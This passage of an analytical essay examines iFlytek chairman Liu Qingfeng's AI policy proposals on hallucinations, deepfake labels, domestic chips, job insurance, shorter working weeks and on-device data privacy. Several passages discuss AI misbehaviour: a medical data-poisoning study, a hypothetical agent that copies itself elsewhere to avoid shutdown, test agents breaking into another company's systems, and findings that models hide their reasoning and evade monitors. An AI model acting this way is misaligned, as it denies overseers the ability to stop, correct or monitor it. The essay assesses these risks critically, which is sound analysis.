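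Alber and colleagues came closer in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens, or word fragments, in a training set with medical misinformation written by AI. Models trained on the altered set made more harmful medical errors, yet scored as well as the others on the usual medical tests. Checking the models' answers against a structured database of medical knowledge caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. This was a simulated attack, whereas Liu worries mostly about accidental errors, but it is good evidence for his source database. Medicine is a favourable field for this method, though, because it has large stores of agreed facts about drugs and diseases, and nothing comparable exists for last week's news or the history of a village.

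### Who decides what is credible

Liu proposed that regulators and technology platforms clear away false AI output. In describing the proposal, Zhu does not say who would grade the sources or how someone could challenge a bad grade. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), already keeps a list of news outlets whose reports other websites may republish. A credibility system built on such a list would be quick to set up, but it would measure official standing and could easily treat that as accuracy.

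Liu's proposal could suppress useful warnings like that of the doctor Li Wenliang, who told colleagues in Wuhan at the end of 2019 about patients with what he took to be SARS. The illness was COVID-19, a closely related new disease. The police reprimanded him for making false statements, although he was right about the danger. Under Liu's proposal, his unofficial message might have received a low label or been removed in a clearing, while the official reassurances stayed up. *New sources of inaccuracy* more carefully defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence. By that standard, an early report with little evidence either way is unconfirmed and could be labelled as such.

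Political control makes this harder. The magazine 数字经济 (2026) describes the same loop of false text returning as training data, but treats it as a threat to "public-opinion security" and lists ideological infiltration among the dangers. Software that removes invented medical trials could also remove accurate criticism. The essay about Mao on iFlytek's tablet had already shown how closely filtering for accuracy and filtering for politics are connected in the company's own products.

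Liu's remedies would also help his company, iFlytek. A national database of reliable material would make training cheaper for every developer, and iFlytek already has content-review software. Regulators and platforms would do most of the work of removing false content. Zhu does not report that Liu asked developers to publish how often their models produce false information, which would be a cheaper first step.

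Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360 and a CPPCC member, wanted lighter rules. He argued that regulators should tolerate hallucinations moderately and should not limit a model's creativity for the sake of accuracy, according to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025). He told Zhu that the state could not shut a model down over every mistake and that developers would correct themselves.

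喻, 金 and 苏 (2026) take a sensible position between the two men. In *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值*, they argue that engineers cannot fully remove hallucinations and that the acceptable rate should depend on the use. They suggest trading creativity against accuracy by adjusting a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how often it chooses less likely words. The setting should be lower for a prescription than for a story. But a low temperature only makes the model more predictable, so a model that has learned a falsehood will keep repeating it. Zhou's faith in self-correction is also least convincing in Liu's case, because the developer whose chatbot invented the trial may never see the pages that copied it.

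### Deepfakes and labels

Fu, a reporter for the Financial Associated Press, counted nearly ten deputies and CPPCC members who brought proposals on false AI content or AI fraud that March. The most prominent proposals concerned deepfakes, artificial images, videos or recordings that imitate a real person. Zhu mentions deepfakes of Elon Musk and the infectious-disease specialist Zhang Wenhong that swindlers used to win people's trust.

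Lei Jun of Xiaomi wanted a law devoted to face-swapping and voice imitation. It would set limits on use and improve the rules of evidence for victims, according to 科技日报's *两会代表委员共话科普新愿景* (2025). He also wanted heavier criminal penalties and support for platforms that develop detection tools. Li Dongsheng, chairman of the electronics maker TCL, wanted companies whose software makes such content to label it, and users to declare it when they post it. He told Fu that the state should announce the penalties early but could delay applying them, to give companies time to prepare.

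Liu made his clearest statement on labelling at a copyright conference in Hefei in August 2025. According to China IPR, he said that anyone could use AI-generated content but that it must be strictly labelled. He also warned that generative AI could fabricate public figures, create false information and leak private details. His claim that anyone could use AI-generated content was too categorical, since a Beijing court had recognised a user's copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2023.

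The government had already settled its labelling policy by the time of the conference. The CAC published draft labelling rules in September 2024, six months before Liu's hallucination proposal. It issued the final version with three other agencies in March 2025, to take effect on 1 September. Earlier rules, in force since January 2023, already required labels on some synthetic faces and voices. Liu was therefore supporting existing policy, and Li was asking the government to speed up rules it had nearly finished.

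The rules require both a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's metadata, the technical information stored with the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and add a warning if they find it. If they don't find one but detect other signs of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI output.

These labels show how content was made, while the labels in Liu's proposal would show how far to trust it. The official labels apply to AI text even when it is accurate, but not to lies written by people. They could still slow Liu's loop by helping developers keep AI text out of their training data, but anyone who copies a paragraph into a new page can leave both labels behind. They are even weaker against fraud, because a scammer who clones a voice to ask for money will not disclose that it is artificial. Lei's penalties and evidence rules address that crime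 more directly.

iFlytek is on both sides of this problem. It sells speech synthesis, including voice cloning, and China IPR reports that it is developing digital watermarks, hidden marks in text or video that help people check whether the content is authentic. Watermarks can identify the output of companies that cooperate. They do nothing about a criminal who uses a different program.

### DeepSeek and state purchasing

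DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and its R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a low price. iFlytek had accepted years of extra cost to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's success was awkward for Liu because buyers might reasonably ask why iFlytek had accepted that cost if a Chinese company could do so well on foreign hardware.

Liu's requests that March addressed problems DeepSeek had not solved. *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025) reports that he wanted special funding for companies that develop Chinese AI chips and for those that train large models on them. He also wanted the state to encourage state-owned enterprises to prioritize models developed on those chips. He said software for Chinese chips was still weak, with gaps in training frameworks and development tools. 环球网 reports that Zhang Yunquan, also at the session, described a shortage of high-end computing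 capacity and called for national clusters of Chinese chips.

Liu's purchasing request was narrower than his 2024 one, which had favoured Chinese models in general outside sensitive fields. The new preference depended on the chips used to train a model. Under that rule, DeepSeek would have lost its priority while government offices and state companies were rushing to install it, and iFlytek would have gained.

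To support the request, Liu claimed that every publicly downloadable large model except Spark had been trained on Nvidia chips. The claim, as Ma reports it, is wrong. Google had trained its downloadable Gemma models on its own chips, and China Telecom had trained TeleChat2, released in 2024, on Chinese hardware. Liu was right, however, that few downloadable large models had been trained without Nvidia chips.

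There is a fair case for helping these companies. Programming tools improve when many people use them and report faults, and few developers will choose an immature chip without some reward. Working with Chinese chips also takes iFlytek time and money. 唐辰同学 (2026) writes in *刘庆峰交出科大讯飞半张AI答卷* that the company needs three to six months to adapt each major new algorithm to them. Its research spending has been about 25 percent of revenue for several quarters, compared with 15 to 20 percent at most listed Chinese software companies. In the first nine months of 2026 it lost 763 million yuan, excluding one-off items.

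Those figures also show how much iFlytek would gain from guaranteed state customers. Funding for chips and programming tools would help any developer willing to use them, while a purchasing preference would help the few companies with finished models and give them less reason to match DeepSeek on quality or price. The government could limit that damage by requiring the favoured models to pass the kind of independent test Liu requested in 2024.

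### Schools and clinics

Liu also asked the state to add AI skills to the national curriculum standards and adjust the university entrance examination to match, 科技日报 reports. Pupils would learn to work with machines and think across subjects. He exaggerated in saying that the European Union and the United States had already made general AI education compulsory, since neither has a common compulsory school curriculum. He also continued to promote AI for local doctors, and iFlytek's diagnostic assistant covered more than 800 counties and districts by November 2026, according to 人民日报's *科大讯飞刘庆峰：在自主可控的技术底座上持续创新，推动安全可信AI应用* (2026). The doctor still makes the final decision. Both proposals would enlarge markets that iFlytek already serves.

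### Insurance against losing a job to AI

In 2023 Liu asked for research into job losses. In 2025, according to Sun's *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?*, he proposed that China pilot a special AI unemployment insurance, led by the government and run commercially. A dedicated fund would protect the most vulnerable jobs, and the state would encourage insurers to sell their own policies. An early-warning system for unemployment would cover manufacturing regions such as the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas. Companies that use AI on a large scale would report how many jobs it had displaced and what they planned to do for the workers. Low-income groups would get free training in AI skills.

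The hardest part of this insurance is deciding when AI has caused a job loss. A call centre with 100 employees might install a telephone robot, lose a large customer in the same year and dismiss 40 people. The robot may have caused all 40 dismissals or only ten, and the manager may not know which. Someone the call centre would otherwise have hired the following year has no lost job to claim for. Sun reports no test for such cases, and no rule on who would pay the premiums or how long a worker could draw benefits.

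If companies had to pay for job-loss insurance according to the number of displaced jobs they reported, they would have good reason to describe dismissals as ordinary restructuring. If workers paid, those most at risk of losing their jobs would face the highest premiums. Private insurance works best when few customers claim at the same time, but a new AI model can threaten the same occupation everywhere at once. That is a strong reason for government backing, although such backing leaves taxpayers with the largest risks.

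One way to raise the money would be a "robot tax", which would pass some of companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers. Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at a government think tank, mentioned the idea in Bloomberg Law's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025). Liu's plan would put the reporting duty on companies that use AI at scale, many of them potential iFlytek customers. Sun does not report any special charge on companies that sell AI. A safety net would also make it politically easier for these potential customers to automate, which gives Liu a commercial reason to want one, though workers would benefit too.

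Employers and employees in China already pay for ordinary unemployment insurance, which covers people who lose their jobs involuntarily, whatever the cause. Extending it to more workers would avoid the problem of attribution, since workers would not need to prove that they lost their job to automation. The economist 蔡昉 takes this broader approach in *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025), arguing for universal social protection and a larger share of national income for social spending. Liu's scheme would probably cost less and could start sooner in a few cities, but his early-warning system would be useful under either approach.

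The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 later called for more AI skills training and better assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document*. Li's *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (2026) reports that the labour ministry said in January 2026 it was drafting a document on AI and jobs. Even so, China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* found that China still lacked systematic early warning. Another deputy, Ma Yide, proposed formal assessments of AI's effect on employment.

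*暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前* (李少婷, 2026) summarises an opinion on adapting employment to AI that the State Council's General Office issued on 23 October 2026. The opinion calls for care over how widely and how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI. That would protect workers by slowing their replacement, whereas Liu's insurance would compensate them after they lose their jobs. None of these accounts mentions a separate AI unemployment insurance. By the time the opinion was issued, Liu had made a broader social safety net his first proposal of 2026.

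## Loss of control, work and data security, 2026

### The proposals of March 2026

Liu's proposals in March 2026 were mainly about health, training and small businesses. He described them to China Securities Journal in the interview *AI将成为全民智能助手* (2026). For public health, he wanted the state to set entry standards for AI "family doctors" and health assistants, with requirements for data security and accuracy. The state would also assess the products' quality and keep monitoring how well they worked. Rules would define when and how the products could be used and who was responsible, and would strictly protect privacy.

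These conditions go further than his health proposals of 2022 and 2023, which were mostly about getting clinics and schools to adopt AI. But Liu also asked the state to include AI services in publicly funded basic health care. Together, the two requests would create a large market that only approved products could enter, and iFlytek's diagnostic assistant is already in wide use. The effect would depend largely on how accurate a product had to be and who tested it, and Liu gave the newspaper no details on either.

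He also proposed a national programme on AI and rare diseases. Medical AI companies with proven clinical results would work with specialist hospitals and drug makers on diagnosis, treatment decisions, new drugs and clinical trials. Pilot schemes across the country would try to find patients earlier. He wanted general AI lessons in schools, practical courses on working with AI in vocational colleges, degrees that combine AI with other subjects, and more online AI courses for adults.

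Finally, he proposed helping "one-person companies", whose owners use AI to do work that once needed staff. He suggested simpler registration and compliance, suitable tax rules, easier loans, and subsidies for computing power and software. But six months later, according to *刘庆峰对话清北学子*, Liu told students that 99.9 percent of ventures in which one person runs finance, research, sales and management with a large model would fail. He said the model could do 95 to 99 percent of the basic work, but experts had to check the critical remainder. A one-person company need not take on all of those functions, but software subsidies would benefit sellers such as iFlytek even if most of the new companies failed.

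In October Liu told 李少婷 that his "number one" proposal that year had been a social safety net. The March interview covers retraining and small businesses but not a safety net, so the evidence for this proposal is his own later remark. He said society would run into trouble without minimum protection, but he didn't say who would qualify, how much they would get or who would pay.

### Self-awareness and loss of control

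Liu gave the October interview on the 22nd, during iFlytek's annual developers' conference in Beijing. Several scientists and technology executives had recently warned about AI, and 李少婷 asked him about the danger. He answered that AI has no real self-awareness and that nothing yet supports the fear of a complete loss of control. He said that programs can imitate emotion, but that he sees no algorithm that could produce a self. He also said that systems that seem to rewrite their own code are carrying out human orders in a restricted environment, and that people decide what they can do.

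He thought developers had made no major advance in basic training methods over the past year and had mostly relied on larger models and more good data. He could not say whether this approach would eventually produce self-awareness. The danger he sees now is that someone could misuse a very strong model, with no limits on its application, to break into computer systems or steal a bank's secrets.

Misuse is a real danger, but Liu's argument about self-awareness is weak. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. For that to happen, a system needs a goal, a way to resist or avoid correction, and enough ability to succeed, but it doesn't need to be self-aware. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its booking website running and lets it rent servers. An engineer shuts the agent down to fix a fault. If the agent has already started a copy of itself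 elsewhere because a shutdown would interrupt the website, the engineer has a control problem, even though the agent is only following its original order.

Liu's point about restricted environments is stronger, because an agent that cannot rent servers cannot make that copy. But the restrictions have to work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their intended limits and broke into another company's systems. That was far from the complete loss of control Liu had in mind, but it is good evidence that developers can fail to enforce the limits they set.

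The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is more worried than Liu. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. Recent models also got past a monitor more often when researchers told them to escape from weak simulated environments. Because the researchers ordered the escapes, this result doesn't show that models would try to escape on their own, but it does mean that people may find it harder to notice if they do. These findings don't depend on whether a model is self-aware.

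Liu had offered a better test of control a month earlier, when he told the students that mastering a large model means being able to judge whether its output is right. He said that undetected faults in code or in an industrial control system could cause great losses. iFlytek applies a version of this test to its own recruits. According to *当AI拿走“新手任务”，年轻人靠什么进场？* (予欣, 2026), this year's graduates had to pass training in skills such as code review before the company let them use AI. By Liu's standard, people start to lose control when they rely on answers they cannot check, which can happen well before any machine becomes self-aware.

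Liu's emphasis on misuse and employment also suits a company that sells models, because governments, employers and users would have to do most of the work of preventing misuse and protecting workers. If the main danger came from the models themselves, developers would have to test more before release, and some might have to delay or withdraw a product.

### The shorter working week

Liu considers employment more urgent than loss of control. He told 李少婷 that within perhaps five years, and at most ten, 10 to 20 percent of people might be able to produce everything that society now needs. He asked whether the working week could fall from five days to three and the working day from eight hours to four, so that more people could keep a job and a sense of achievement. He said society might also have to pay for activities that do not count as work today, such as exercising every day or singing well.

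If 10 to 20 of every 100 workers could do all the work in a 40-hour week, the total needed would fall from 4,000 hours a week to between 400 and 800. Under Liu's shorter, 12-hour week, 33 to 67 people could share that work, and the rest would need the safety net or one of the new paid activities. Those who kept a job would need more than three times today's hourly pay to earn the same weekly income. The money could come from the machines' higher output, but only if companies or the state passed it on, and Liu did not explain how they would.

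The calculation also assumes that people will want no more than they have now. They may well want more care, teaching or entertainment as other things get cheaper, and meeting some of that demand would create work. Liu's forecast is about current needs, so it is not a forecast that 80 to 90 percent of people will be unemployed.

China's overall unemployment rate has shown little sign of such a change so far. The urban rate averaged 5.2 percent in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier, 人民日报 reported in November. The newspaper also acknowledged online complaints about how hard it was to find work. The average can obscure difficulties among new graduates, and it excludes people who have stopped looking. Still, the rate would probably have risen if AI had already replaced a large share of workers.

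In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital, for example, must decide who is responsible for mistakes, retrain staff and change procedures before it can use a new system fully. Their view seems more plausible than Liu's five years, and his own remarks support it. If experts must still check the most critical 1 percent of the work, companies will need to keep and train those experts, and checking may take much more than 1 percent of the time. Ten years is harder to rule out, because models may learn to do much of the checking too.

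### The State Council's employment opinion

On 23 October 2026, the day after Liu's interview, the State Council published an opinion on AI and employment to guide ministries and local governments. In it, the council urges caution in labour-intensive industries. 李少婷 reports that the council is aiming for "employment-friendly" development and asks officials to minimise harm to workers.

The available reports do not link the opinion to Liu, and the government had been preparing policy on the subject for a year. In October 2025, according to China Policy, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for better assessment of how new technology affects employment. The labour ministry was drafting its document by January 2026. In March the premier promised measures in his work report, and the labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, said they were under study, according to Cheng (2026), *China to leverage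 AI in push to boost job creation, upgrade*. By June the phrase "employment-friendly" had appeared in the state's employment plan for 2026 to 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划*. On 10 October the ministry announced a programme to promote employment as AI develops, 封面新闻 (2026) reported.

Liu had asked for an early-warning system for unemployment in March 2025, before the Central Committee's decision, so he may have had some influence on the general direction. But other deputies and the ministry were working on the same problem. The opinion calls for slower automation, which Liu had not requested. His October remarks, like his 2025 insurance plan, were about helping people adapt to automation, and a slowdown would probably reduce iFlytek's sales.

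### Keeping data on the device

Liu's technical answer to data leaks is a device-cloud system, in which a small model on the user's device shares the work with a large one in a data centre. iFlytek released its version, Spark X2.6, on the day of the interview. Liu explains in 赵广立 (2026), *敏感数据留在端，复杂任务交给云*, that people now send every question to the cloud, including many that a small model could answer. Handling those on the device costs less and keeps the user's information off public networks.

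When a request arrives, the system assesses how hard the task is, whether the small model can do it and how sensitive the data is. It then runs the task on the device, in the cloud or on both, with the two models dividing the work or the large one guiding the small one. The device masks any sensitive information before sending it out. A clinic's computer, for example, might replace a patient's name and telephone number with codes, send the medical question to the cloud and put the real details back into the answer.

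iFlytek demonstrated a purely local task with the files of a robot company's chief executive. The small model compared weekly reports, purchasing notices and emails, and found that staff were following up the same customer's project twice. A second demonstration used both models to review a purchasing contract and produce a Word file with marked corrections.

Liu hopes that devices will eventually handle 60 percent of uses alone and another 30 percent with help from the cloud, leaving 10 percent for the large model, according to 财联社 (2026). The table applies this target to 1,000 requests.

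| Route | Requests | What leaves the device | What could still expose the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device only | 600 | Nothing | Theft of the device or malicious software |
| Device and cloud | 300 | Part of the task, masked where necessary | Details that the masking misses |
| Cloud only | 100 | The task, masked where necessary | Missed details, or the provider's storage and staff |

iFlytek reports that the system chooses the right route 96.1 percent of the time. At that rate, it would send about 39 of the 1,000 requests the wrong way. Some of these mistakes would affect only quality, as when a difficult legal question stays with the small model and gets a poor answer. Others would send private material to the cloud unnecessarily. The published figure does not separate the two, so the number of privacy errors could be anywhere from none to all 39.

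Even with perfect routing, 400 requests would still involve the cloud, and their privacy would depend on masking. iFlytek's announcement, as 赵广立 reports it, includes no error rate for masking. Removing a name is often not enough, because a rare disease, an age and the name of a small town can together identify a patient. The 96.1 percent figure measures how well the system routes requests, so it is weak evidence about privacy.

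The 60 percent target also looks ambitious for harder tasks. Spark X2.6-4B, the small model, covers 41.9 percent of agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes several steps to finish a job. The two percentages measure different things, so the target might still be realistic for a mix of requests that includes many simple questions.

Keeping data local is still a good idea, because a cloud provider cannot lose or misuse information it never receives, and the device doesn't need to mask data it keeps. But Liu also wants far more devices. In March he described AI in glasses, watches, desk lamps and robots that greet people at the door, all able to sense their surroundings. A household could send a smaller share of its data to the cloud and still have much more of its life recorded. iFlytek would profit from both the devices and the models.

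### Full-stack self-reliance

Liu wants the device-cloud model to run on technology under Chinese control, an aim he calls full-stack self-reliance (全栈自主可控). He divided it into four parts for 李少婷:

- Chinese chips, for training models as well as for running finished ones
- command of the algorithms and the ability to keep improving them
- the ability to collect, clean and manage data, without depending on distillation, in which one model learns from another's output
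- hardware and software built together for particular industries

The first part matters most to him. Many Chinese companies train a model on foreign chips and then use Chinese ones to answer customers, and Liu says only training on Chinese chips removes the risk of being cut off. He is mostly right, because a company that loses its training chips can keep running its current model but will struggle to make a better one. The fourth part has less to do with independence, since a company could build excellent classroom tablets with foreign chips. iFlytek's main business is combining AI with devices for schools, clinics and offices.

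Liu acknowledged that Chinese chips still lag in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can fetch data, and that the training software he had called weak in 2025 is still immature. He said that a complex mathematical task that takes a month to complete and verify on Nvidia chips might be only 80 percent done after half a year on Chinese ones. At that rate, the whole task would take seven and a half months.

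This is hard to reconcile with iFlytek's publicity. 予欣 writes that the company raised its training efficiency on Chinese chips from 30 percent to 93 percent of that of an A800 cluster of the same size. Liu's example and the 93 percent figure could both be true. The A800 is an old Nvidia product, so nearly matching it still leaves a large gap with newer chips, and the figure applies to a kind of training that iFlytek's engineers have spent a long time improving. A new task may need software that nobody has yet adapted to Chinese hardware. Liu's example is probably the more useful guide for a developer choosing chips.

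He nevertheless expects Chinese computing power to match the best in the world within two years, by about October 2028. He did not say whether he meant single chips, large clusters or the software as well. Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which would use more electricity. Matching Nvidia in all three areas within two years seems unlikely if a difficult job now takes more than seven times as long, especially as Nvidia will keep improving its own products.

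Liu's longer-term hope is quantum computing, which uses the behaviour of very small objects such as single atoms to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. He told 李少婷 that if it could be combined with current training methods within three to five years, computing power might grow by thousands of times or more. iFlytek has also invested in the field. 张 (2026) reports that in April 2026 it helped set up 量智开物, a company for AI and quantum computing, with a business that grew out of Tsinghua University. At the launch, Liu argued that AI's demand for chips and energy would outgrow what the world could supply.

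The new company's first two results were AI programs that help quantum computers. One rearranges more than 10,000 atoms in under 20 milliseconds, and the other helps to correct errors. Neither is evidence that a quantum computer can train a large model faster, which Liu's forecast requires. In April, Liu said it was too early to claim that commercial use was even close. He set the company no business targets and thought it might produce worthwhile results in five to ten years. That is a more sensible basis for a research programme than the three to five years he mentioned in October.

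### What "safe and trustworthy" means

In an article for 人民日报 in November 2026, Liu treated safety and Chinese control as separate conditions. He wrote that an AI system is "safe and trustworthy" (安全可信) if its designers have decided which data it may use, which operations a person must confirm, which judgements a professional must review and how to trace the cause when something goes wrong. A system that marks homework, for example, must also explain the answers correctly, show suitable content and protect the pupils' information.

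This is more useful than his argument about self-awareness because it gives people something to check. If the agent that runs the booking website had to ask before renting a server, the engineer could refuse, whatever anyone believed about the agent's mind. The definition still needs details, because a person who must confirm hundreds of operations a day may approve them without reading, and a company that writes its own list of risky operations has a reason to keep it short. Liu did not propose in the article that an outside body check these arrangements.

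Chinese control makes a system safer in some ways. It reduces the risk of a foreign cut-off and lets Chinese engineers inspect and repair more of a system they built. For a power grid or an army, these are strong reasons to accept slower hardware.

Domestic control does little about most of the other dangers Liu has raised. A model that runs on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia ones can still recommend the wrong drug, produce hallucinated data, help a criminal break into a bank or miss a patient's address when it masks a file. Chinese ownership also does not protect people from misuse by the Chinese authorities, which is the concern behind the criticism of iFlytek's police work. Slower chips could make safety harder, because developers need computing power to test a model and to retrain it when they find a fault.
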